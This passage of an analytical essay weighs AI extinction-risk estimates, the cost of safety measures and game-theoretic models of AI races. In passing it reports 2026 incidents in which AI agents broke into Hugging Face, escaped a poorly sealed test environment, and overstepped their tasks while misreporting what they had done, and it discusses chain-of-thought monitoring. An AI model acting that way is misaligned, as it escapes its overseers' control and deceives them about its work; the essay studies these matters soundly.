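Current and former employees of AI companies have been blunter. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary changed "within the next decade" to "this decade," which would leave about three years. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest. Klainerman (2026)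 collects other estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

| Who | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 10% (median) |
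| Hubinger | Extinction | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| AI experts, spring 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 5% (median) |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.4% (median) |

Company reports on particular models are far less alarming. OpenAI rates a model by what it can do, such as whether it could mount serious cyberattacks without help, and gives no probability of disaster. In February 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it as very low but not negligible. That is compatible with Amodei's 25%, since the report covered one model and he was talking about where the technology is heading.

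A developer decides about one model at a time. If each of 50 releases carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, which a safety report might well call very low, the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. A company could believe that the series as a whole is dangerous and still never judge any one release dangerous enough to stop.

### Why skeptics would not slow down

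Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks researchers are trying to control a machine nobody knows how to build. In a 2024 post on X, he imagined someone in 1925 calling for urgent work on controlling aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He wrote that nobody could have made such jets safe before the turbojet existed, and that engineers later did it through decades of refinement, without any magic recipe. He also rejects the idea that an intelligent system would naturally want to dominate people.

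LeCun shares the premise of Russell's bridge comparison, that control is part of building AI. Russell concludes that work on control should come first, while LeCun concludes that control will come with the design. LeCun's conclusion depends on early failures being small enough to learn from, as they were in aviation, where the industry carried on after crashes that killed hundreds of people at a time. People who expect AI to cross a threshold suddenly will not accept that assumption.

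Narayanan and Kapoor make a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods, which can be fast, from adoption, which they expect to take decades, as it did with electricity. They argue that hospitals, banks and power companies will not give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in smaller ones, where a system that badly misreads its instructions will fail first. They add that people can control AI from outside by limiting its access, monitoring and auditing it, and shutting it off automatically, as engineers already do with other systems. So they want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They oppose drastic restrictions on who may build AI, because these would concentrate power in a few companies and create a single point of failure.

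The events of summer 2026 count against part of this argument. OpenAI's agents were still in a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so slow adoption could not have protected anyone. But OpenAI had left out the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and afterwards it turned to ordinary remedies such as cutting the internet connection. An incident in which good conventional controls were in place and failed would weaken their argument much more. The September escape from a supposedly sealed environment comes closer to this, although OpenAI later found that it had been poorly sealed.

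Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician, calls making AI perform its tasks reliably "a practical engineering challenge" and treats the escape of a superintelligent system as a separate fear. That fear depends on AI that keeps improving itself without people, and he thinks nobody has shown anything close to it. He compares the problem to making life from simple chemicals, where researchers can produce many of the parts but cannot get them to sustain one another. The analogy shows that working parts do not guarantee a working whole, but it gives no estimate of how long the remaining step will take in AI. Although he does not share the fear, Klainerman wants companies to stop chasing superintelligence and build tools for science and medicine instead.

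Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects to the way people argue for the danger. She said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof. In the same article, Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily produce a virus that kills everyone. He says the order of assembly, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right, and that if this were easy, designing drugs would be easy too. Xing's point weakens the case for one route to extinction, but Hubinger and Coxon are worried about systems much more capable than today's, and nobody can say in advance which route such a system would take.

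A skeptic can accept every engineering practice in this debate, including withholding a faulty model, and still see no reason to slow the field as a whole. Civil engineers kept building bridges after the Quebec Bridge collapsed. The reliability framing gives builders a reason to fix only the dangers they believe in.

### Who benefits from the estimate

Engineering estimates of risk can also be biased toward what an employer needs. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, asked people at NASA how often a flight would end in disaster. Working engineers said about one in 100. Managers said one in 100,000, which would mean losing one shuttle in nearly 300 years of daily launches. Feynman suggested that managers may have wanted to reassure the government and keep its funding. NASA eventually lost two shuttles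 in 135 flights, or about one in 68. The flight record showed that the managers were wrong, but estimates of the risk of extinction can never be checked against a record of extinctions.

AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down the risk. Warnings of extinction advertise how powerful their products are and may lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford, but they also frighten customers and invite regulators. Safety researchers' careers depend on the danger being real, while many of their colleagues own shares whose value depends on the public not minding it. When the nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former laboratory employees, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade concedes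 that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

Skeptics also have interests at stake. LeCun worked for more than a decade at a company that stood to gain from light regulation, and he has since founded one that develops an alternative to the language models he criticizes. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but they do mean that the people whose estimates determine whether a system gets built have the most to gain from a convenient answer.

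A high estimate does not always lead to restraint. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high, but he stays at the company because he believes his work lowers the risk. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need one another's cooperation and could simply stop.

### One optimist is enough

Even if every developer is honest, careful and willing to stop, disagreement about the risk can lead one of them to go ahead when it should not. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any member of a group can act alone, and each judges independently whether the act is wise, the act happens if a single member wrongly decides that it is.

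Take a project that is in fact too dangerous to carry out. If each developer has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all of *n* developers hold back is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8ⁿ:

| Developers | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

Ten developers would each have to cut their error rate to about 2.2% to bring the figure back down to 20%. No one in this example is racing. The developers would all prefer to stop if they knew the truth, and the one that proceeds is the one with the most overoptimistic estimate.

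The formula assumes that the developers err independently. AI developers read the same papers, hire from one another and run similar tests, so their mistakes probably overlap. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 20%, so the real figure lies between 20% and 89%. But the survey answers suggest that opinions differ a great deal. A quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less. If ten company heads held views as varied as theirs, the chance that at least one would be in that group would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%.

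Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that members of such a group share their evidence before acting, or let the group decide by a vote. Failing that, a member about to go ahead should consider why the others did not. A developer that is alone in thinking a system safe has some reason to doubt its own estimate. The curse can also work in reverse when any one person can block an action. OpenAI's proposed rules for training runs would let a single reviewer veto a run. If three reviewers each had a 20% chance of wrongly judging a safe run dangerous, they would block it about half the time. That error delays the run, so it is the better one to risk when the opposite error might be irreversible.

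### The calculation at Los Alamos

Physicists once settled, mostly by calculation, whether a weapon they were designing would endanger everyone, themselves included. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer brought a small group to Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb. Edward Teller, who later headed the reactor safety committee, raised the possibility that the explosion would heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, and that the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen. The physicists kept checking at Los Alamos, and they tested the bomb in July 1945.

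Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. For the fire to spread, fusing nitrogen has to release energy faster than the hot gas radiates it away. Nobody had measured the reaction well, so they assumed that nitrogen was far more reactive than they had reason to expect. They still found that radiation losses exceeded the energy released at every temperature. The margin was smallest, a factor of about 1.6, at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could reach, and a further effect would add to the losses there. But they wrote that the argument was complex, that it lacked satisfactory experimental support, and that more work was highly desirable.

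The method worked because ignition depended on a single comparison of energy in and energy out, and because the physicists could overstate the danger and still find that ignition would not happen. They did not need to agree on a probability. Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible and that probability was irrelevant. Anyone who did the calculation would get the same answer, whether or not they wanted the bomb.

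Calculations of this sort can go wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. Fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two cases in *The Precipice* (2020) to warn against trusting even good physicists completely.

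Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to attempt something similar by calculating the probability of losing control of a very advanced AI. He calls this the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who oversaw much of the bomb research. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three colleagues at MIT had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four kinds of game. At a large skill gap that they chose in advance, the supervisor succeeded in about 52% of debates and in fewer than 14% of cases in each of the other three games. Because these rates were measured rather than guessed, they are better evidence than a survey. But the games are only a proxy for real oversight, and no law like the one for radiation connects scores in them to what a much stronger system would do.

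The closest match to the 1946 method is an argument from inability, in which a developer assumes that its model has the worst possible intentions, much as the physicists assumed that nitrogen was very reactive, and shows that the model still could not do serious damage. For years this was easy, because models were too weak to plan or carry out an attack. By August 2026 OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra could carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, so it could no longer make that argument for one kind of harm. A developer could make the same worst-case assumption and try to show that the barriers around the model would hold, but OpenAI's barriers did not hold in 2026. A developer could also try to show what the model is trying to do, but researchers do not yet have the theory of its internal workings that this would require.

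## What safety costs the builder

A bridge builder pays for a safety margin mostly in steel and can read the price off an invoice. An AI developer's bill is harder to read, because safety work can make a model more useful, but it can also make it weaker, later or more expensive to run. To test premise 3, that safety is mostly part of making the system work, it helps to separate four kinds of cost:

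- **Product work**, such as training a model to stay within the task it was given.
- **Checks**, such as testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack.
- **Lost capability**, when safety training makes a model worse at other things.
- **Delay**, when a developer holds a model back.

The test for each safety measure is again whether a developer with no rival would adopt it. If the developer would do so only because nobody could overtake it in the meantime, then a developer with a rival would sacrifice some of its competitive position by adopting the measure.

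### Safety that customers pay for

Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak counts safety and alignment among an AI system's capabilities in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, on the blog Windows on Theory. On that view, they should improve like other capabilities, and developers will put more resources into them as people use AI for more important things, because a hospital or a bank will pay for a system it can trust. Barak sees some truth in this, and he expects safety to become critical to usefulness as models turn into agents that act for their users.

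Even a developer with no rivals would pay for this work, since it sells more if customers trust its agent with their email and bank accounts. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the blogger Rohit Krishnan regards much of AI safety as ordinary engineering, such as stopping a model from inventing facts or flattering its users, and says that companies might simply call it "product". OpenAI's reasons for canceling GPT-6.1 Astra fit this description well, since the model overstepped its tasks and misreported what it had done.

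Barak still thinks that safety will not come about on its own, because markets adapt too slowly. His example is aviation, where airlines, passengers and manufacturers all want planes to land safely. Only about one commercial flight in 16 million now ends in a fatal accident, but deaths per passenger-kilometer took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100. That is one halving about every seven and a half years, even though everyone could see the crashes.

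AI developers have less time than airlines had, and Barak expects progress within a decade comparable to going from bicycles to spaceships. They also lack a single measure like an airline's count of safe landings, because a general-purpose system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. Barak uses an example from computer security to show how slowly people adopt fixes. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks emerged in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020 because people had not installed the fix, which had been available the whole time.

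The incidents of 2026 suggest another limit to market pressure. Customers reward safety in the products they use, but not in internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Premise 3 therefore holds only for faults that customers would notice, and only when customers respond to them.

### Checks that add 1% or 2%

The cost of checks before release is easier to estimate. Scott Alexander's essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses American proposals such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under these proposals, the largest companies would publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

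Alexander guesses that METR and Apollo Research, which already run safety tests, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company that has to pay higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the real cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of the training cost. He adds another 1% for rules that might follow, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

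Alexander estimates that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that a tenfold lead is worth one to two years. If the rules make American training runs cost 2% more, the lead falls to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8 to one. On a logarithmic scale where a tenfold lead is one unit, the loss is log₁₀(1.02), or about 0.0086 units, which shortens the lead by between three and six days.

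Krishnan replies that nobody can separate the cost of compliance from the rest of a company's work. Facebook's legal department has about 2.5% of the company's 80,000 employees, but he thinks it slows the business by far more than that. He concedes that the lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth it. He also worries that rules will pile up, as financial rules did after 2008, and that more compliance will put off the young researchers the companies want to hire. One reader answered that the researchers he knows generally want to build powerful AI with care, and that many moved to Anthropic.

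Krishnan overlooks that Alexander's tenfold markup already allows for friction. But the markup is based on a few conversations, and Krishnan doesn't measure the slowdown at Facebook either. If friction were ten times worse than the markup allows for and the rules added 20% to costs, the same conversion would give a loss of one to two months. Alexander also considers ten rules that each add 10%. Together they would multiply costs by 2.6 and cut the tenfold lead to about 3.9, and he accepts that increases this large might decide a close race.

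Some rules could help the leader. Alexander points out that a data center secure enough to keep a hostile AI in also keeps foreign spies out, and that SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased models from theft. Chips that report their location would help governments verify a future pause and stop chip smuggling. He cites a projection from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America will add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if there is no smuggling, but only ten times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. A rule that stopped even a small part of the smuggling would make up for a 2% cost.

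Krishnan answers that companies already guard models worth billions of dollars, and that stolen secrets do not seem to drive Chinese progress. Distillation, which means training a model on answers obtained through ordinary access to a stronger one, may matter more. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people credit distillation for much of China's recent progress, though several Chinese companies deny it. Anthropic has strengthened its defenses against distillation. A company would do that for commercial reasons, even without safety concerns.

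The estimate of 1% or 2% leaves out the delay from acting on a bad result. The bills that Alexander describes would require companies to test and report, but a developer that fails its own test still has to decide what to do. If a check has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that takes three months to repair, the expected delay is about nine days, which is more than the full 2%. A developer with no rival would run the check, at least where the danger threatens the company itself, because it has time to make the repair, while a developer in a close race might prefer not to learn about a fault that would slow it down.

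### What safety training takes away

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the capability that a model loses through safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured it in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The paper tested a model called s1.1-32B on three benchmarks of competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Reasoning training had raised the model's average score from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%.

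The researchers then trained the model on 1,000 examples of refusals. Short, fixed refusals cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but the average score fell to 32.5%, lower than before the model had learned to reason. Longer refusals that reasoned about the request lowered the average score by only 7.1 points, but left harmful answers at 30.8%. Another model, LIMO-32B, lost eight points on the science benchmark after training on the longer refusals, and its rate of harmful answers rose by a point.

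Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage came from the examples' style. Other models or people had written them, so the training also pulled the model away from its own way of reasoning. Standard safety training cut the average score of s1.1-7B, a smaller model, from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the examples. When the researchers had the model restate the same examples in its own words before training on them, it scored between 42.3% and 48.7% and stayed about as safe. Much of the loss therefore came from a crude training method, but even the best result was nine points below the original model's score.

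Later methods claim to remove the tax entirely. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train a model on safety and reasoning problems together. Training changes a model in many small steps. If *g*ₛ is the step that would improve safety and *g*ᵣ is the step that would improve reasoning, the two conflict when their product *g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ is negative. The method then removes the conflicting part:

*g*ₛ′ = *g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ / |*g*ᵣ|²) × *g*ᵣ

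A safety step of (3, −4), where the second number is movement toward better reasoning, would set reasoning back by 4. Correcting the step to (3, 0) leaves reasoning unaffected but shortens the step from 5 to 3, which slows safety training. The guarantee that reasoning is unaffected is exact only for very small steps, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning problem that the developer trains on.

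The safer version of a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) averaged 73.84% over five benchmarks, compared with 73.35% for the original. But the average would have fallen if the safer version had not solved one more problem than the original in one of the five, a 30-problem mathematics contest. The 14-billion model also lost three points on a test of general knowledge. A 7-billion model lost six points on a coding test, and the largest, with 671 billion, lost 1.3 points on general knowledge. The 7-billion model also refused 22.3% of harmless requests, up from 4.7%. Any company would count those extra refusals as a fault in the product, even if it had no competitors.

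Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, report better results than older methods. Standard training by trial and reward compares several of the model's answers to one question, so the model learns nothing when all of them are unsafe. Their method adds a safe example in such cases, and also rewards the model for helping with harmless requests. All four models tested became safer and scored 0.3 to 4.6 points higher on reasoning, and the models wrongly refused at most 1.2% of harmless requests on one common test. Older methods lowered one of these models' reasoning scores by three to five points.

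| Source | Model | Average reasoning score before safety training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, short refusals | 63.4% | 32.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, longer refusals | 63.4% | 56.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, short refusals | 57.8% | 18.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, the same refusals in its own words | 57.8% | 48.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion parameters | 65.5% | 64.8% |
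| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 76.1% | 80.6% |

The sources use different benchmarks, so only the change within each row means much. Researchers disagree about whether the safety tax is unavoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the word "inevitably" in its definition of the tax and says that even the better methods leave a slight drawback. The later survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that the evidence does not justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. Results from late 2026 support the later survey, at least for refusing harmful requests.

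These experiments don't show that the tax is zero. They compare the safer model with the model the researchers started from. A company in a race would compare it with the model it could have built by spending the same effort on capability alone, and that gap may be larger. The experiments also mostly measure whether a model refuses bad requests. The faults that worried OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 involved agents that went beyond their tasks, and none of these experiments measured what it costs to train that out of a frontier model.

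A monopolist could accept losing a few benchmark points for safety because its customers would have nowhere else to go, but in a race those points can be the whole lead. In September 2026, DeepSeek's best model was 2.3 points behind Anthropic's on LiveBench, a general benchmark, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

### The price of readable reasoning

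Developers can often catch misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought. Researchers call a model monitorable if this works. But long reasoning takes computing power, so developers have a commercial reason to shorten it.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. Another AI model then graded how complete and understandable the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, the grade fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training, which rewarded reasoning that helps predict the answer, recovered 56% of that drop but restored about a fifth of the length that had been cut. If the first training had shortened an answer from 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) to 6,000, for example, the further training would lengthen it to about 6,800. The model did as well as before or better on two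 other benchmarks, so the developer used more computing power but did not lose accuracy.

The tradeoff between shorter reasoning and monitoring may often be milder. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), Lewis-Lim, Tan and others shortened the reasoning of three small models in several ways, then gave the models misleading hints, such as a note that most colleagues favored a wrong diagnosis. A monitor could usually still tell from the reasoning that the hint had swayed the answer, unless the compression was very heavy.

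In 11 of 15 cases, training a model to compress its reasoning made that reasoning a worse guide to how the model would answer similar questions, mainly because the model became less consistent. One model had almost always based its diabetes predictions on glucose levels. After the training, it still cited glucose but no longer reliably based its predictions on it. A clinic would object to that even if it had no interest in AI safety, so here a developer has a product reason to stop compressing the reasoning.

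Ordinary capability training sometimes makes models easier to monitor at no extra expense to the developer. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed two small models through such training and scored, from 0 to 1, how well a monitor caught hidden influences without raising false alarms. With a mix of training tasks, the score rose by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by 0.09 in the next 500. With mathematics alone, it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. Training in instruction following, a skill customers also want, raised the score further even when it came last. The gains did not track the models' ability, so a developer that trains only for capability can't count on them.

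Making answers easy to check can also make them less accurate, an effect researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution so that others can check it. This maintained accuracy, but the developer has to train and run the second model.

Monitoring models in use may be the largest cost. Barak thinks safety may require more computing power for monitoring a model than for running it. If monitoring costs as much as running the model, every task costs twice as much. A monopolist could pass that on to its customers, but a company with rivals would have to ask its customers to pay double for protection that mostly benefits other people, while a competitor that skips the monitoring charges half as much.

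### What a delay gives up

METR tracks progress by task horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If the horizon doubles every four months, a developer that delays all its work by *d* months has a horizon 2^(−*d*/4) times what it would otherwise have had. A two-week delay (*d* ≈ 0.46) shortens the horizon by about 8%, so a model that would have handled ten-hour tasks handles tasks of a little over nine hours. A year's delay loses three doublings, which leaves the horizon at one eighth of what it would have been.

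The table compares this with the position of a developer that starts six months ahead of a rival that doesn't slow down:

| Delay | Horizon compared with no delay | Position against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 92% | 5.5 months ahead |
| One month | 84% | 5 months ahead |
| Three months | 59% | 3 months ahead |
| Six months | 35% | Level |
| One year | 13% | 6 months behind |

If the horizon doubled only every seven months, a two-week delay would reduce it by about 4% and a one-year delay would divide it by 3.3, but the last column would not change.

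Estimates of the lead over Chinese models vary. Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026 that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because tighter export rules were making advanced chips harder to rent. It cited a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, were three to six months behind. It also cited a comparison by Epoch AI, a research group, that put a leading Chinese model six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In April the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, according to Inc. Russia.

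Benchmark scores can make the gap look much smaller or much larger. In October, The Straits Times reported an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the best Chinese models were 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year. By late November, the leading Chinese model scored 47 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%. Neither percentage can be converted into months, because a few points near the top of a test can be much harder to gain than the points below them.

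A two-week pause leaves an American company well ahead of China on any of the estimates in months. But the companies' closest rivals are one another, and the gaps between them are probably much shorter than six months, so a company that paused could lose its place at the top of the market.

The table also overstates the cost of some pauses. It assumes that everything stops, but some work continued during the 2026 pauses. If followers learn partly by copying the leader's models, a leader that releases nothing new also slows them down.

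Delaying a release costs a developer money even if it has no rivals, but competition raises the cost. Suppose a new model would bring in $100 million a week. A two-week delay costs a monopolist about $200 million in sales. If the delay also drives 5% of the business to a competitor for a year, it costs another $260 million. To be financially worthwhile, the delay would have to prevent more than $200 million of damage to the company for a monopolist, and more than $460 million for a company in a race.

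### What the reliability framing covers

Some of these burdens can be compared in units of time using Alexander's conversion. Barak proposes that developers spend a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power on safety, including research, monitoring and other protections, but he gives no number. If American developers set aside a fifth and Chinese developers set aside nothing, a tenfold lead in computing power would shrink to eightfold, a loss of five to ten weeks.

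| Measure | Loss of lead |
|---|---|
| Checks that add 2% to training cost | 3 to 6 days |
| A two-week pause of all work | 2 weeks |
| A fifth of computing power reserved for safety | 5 to 10 weeks |
| A one-year pause | 1 year |

The checks and the short pause are small compared with a lead of six months or more, so a careful builder would accept them whatever its rivals did. Product work doesn't depend on a lead, since it pays for itself as long as customers can see the difference. The reliability framing therefore covers more safety work than people tend to assume when they talk about a race. It also covers a growing part of safety training, as better methods reduce the losses it causes.

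Protection that customers don't see and that keeps costing money, such as heavy monitoring or a large reserve of computing power, is still a sacrifice, and so is any delay that lasts as long as the developer's lead. A developer can't choose how long a delay needs to be. If it finds a fault that it knows how to repair, it may lose a few weeks. If it finds that a model resists correction and nobody knows how to train that out, the delay has no set end, and premise 3 gives the developer no reason to wait. Its reason would have to come from premise 4, under which it weighs the harm it avoids against what a rival gains in the meantime.

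## When restraint pays although the rival does not stop

A developer that halts work until it can control its model avoids some harm and gives its rival time. Under Premise 4, the harm avoided outweighs what the rival gains, even if the rival never halts. Whether that is true depends on how much of the danger goes away when only one developer stops.

### What one builder can remove by stopping

Suppose two builders each have a project with an independent 10% chance of disastrous failure. If the projects are bridges, each builder suffers only from its own failure. If they are reactors in neighboring countries, fallout from either one reaches both. If they are superintelligent AIs, and the first to arrive could defeat or block every later one, only the first one's failure would matter.

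| Whose failure hurts a builder | Its risk if both build | Its risk if only the rival builds | Risk it removes by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own (bridges) | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
| Anyone's (reactors) | 19% | 10% | 9 points |
| Only the first system's (superintelligence, on some views) | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

Stopping alone is worthwhile when the risk it removes, multiplied by the loss from a disaster, exceeds the advantage the builder gives up. A bridge builder meets that condition easily. The reactor builder may meet it, depending on how valuable the reactor is. In the last row, stopping removes no risk because the rival's equally dangerous system arrives instead, so the condition fails however bad the disaster would be.

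The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere was an extreme case of the last row, since a German bomb would have burned the same air. Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Someone who held that view would have joined an agreement not to build the bomb. If the Allies had stopped alone, it would have helped only if the Germans were not going to build one.

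The AI break-ins of 2026 looked more like the reactors. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic each did their own damage, so either company could have reduced the total by stopping, even if the other continued. For the systems that people fear most, whether one company's restraint would help depends on whether the first such system would decide the outcome for everyone.

### A race that the first system decides

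Much of the later work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Abraham and colleagues explain that it relates the precautions each team takes to the teams' research ability, their hostility to one another and what they know about one another's progress. In the simpler model of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, each side either builds superintelligence or does not, and the first system built decides the outcome.

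Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control of its system. Winning with a controlled system is worth *W*, losing to one costs *W*, and a loss of control costs both sides *D*. If neither side builds, nothing changes and both get 0. A side's average payoff in the other cases is:

- (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* if it builds alone
- −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* if only the rival builds
- −*qD* if both build, because each is equally likely to win and the gains and losses cancel out

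With *W* = 10, *D* = 90 and *q* = 20%, the payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **Builder builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

This is a trust dilemma, because holding back is better if the rival holds back and building is better if the rival builds. If *q* were only 5%, building alone would be worth +5, so each side would break an agreement to hold back, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The switch comes when building alone is worth exactly nothing:

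(1 − *q*)*W* = *qD*, so *q* = *W*/(*W* + *D*)

If a loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. The post uses this to answer Hunter Ash's tweet arguing that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model 50% is right only if *D* equals *W*, which would make human extinction no worse than winning the race is good.

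Superforecasters put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.4%. If *q* were that low, *D* would have to be about 41 times *W* for mutual restraint to be stable. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would require a factor of less than nine.

The analysis so far covers restraint by both sides. If the rival builds, a side gets −18 by building too and −26 by holding back. The difference is (1 − *q*)*W*, which is positive whenever *q* is below 100%. Even with a 90% chance of doom, each side would want the remaining 10% chance for itself. So Ash is right on this point. He notes that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, so a country that held back has nothing to retaliate with.

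According to the post, the size of the loser's loss does not affect where the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma. That is correct, because a side that breaks an agreement and builds alone cannot lose the race. But the size of the loss does affect how much a side must trust its rival. In the example, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back exceeds 44%. If the loss were 50 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to 71%. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory can therefore accept the post's mathematics and still refuse to hold back without strong evidence that China will hold back too.

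The result also changes if losing is mild, for example because the winner's system cures the loser's diseases too. If losing carries no penalty, both sides prefer racing over mutual restraint as long as *q* is below about 5%. Game theorists call this deadlock, and even complete trust would not lead the two sides to stop.

The RAND report by Abraham and colleagues reaches a similar result by a different argument, and despite its title it treats the prisoner's dilemma as only one of two cases. Each country develops AI at a normal or an accelerated pace, and exactly one finishes first. Suppose that being first is worth 100 and being second 40, and that a country at normal pace has a 30% chance of beating an accelerated rival. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12. If either country accelerates, both also face a harm, such as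 the risk of an uncontrolled system. If that harm is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 15, they are in a trust dilemma.

The report counts the full shared loss as soon as either country accelerates, so a second accelerating country adds nothing to it. A country whose rival is already accelerating therefore gains 12 by accelerating too, however large the loss is. As with the post, the conclusion that nobody should stop alone follows directly from this assumption about the hazard.

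### A loser that can still cause a disaster

If a misaligned system can cause doom even after losing the race, restraint can be each side's best choice whatever the other does, at least when the chance of misalignment is high enough. The post's author considers this case in reply to a comment.

The author gives no formula, but the payoffs above supply one. Let *r* be the chance that a misaligned system causes doom after an aligned one has won. If both sides build and their failures are independent, the second system adds (1 − *q*)*qr* to the chance of doom. A side that stops alone removes that risk and gives up (1 − *q*)*W*, so stopping pays when

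*qrD* > *W*

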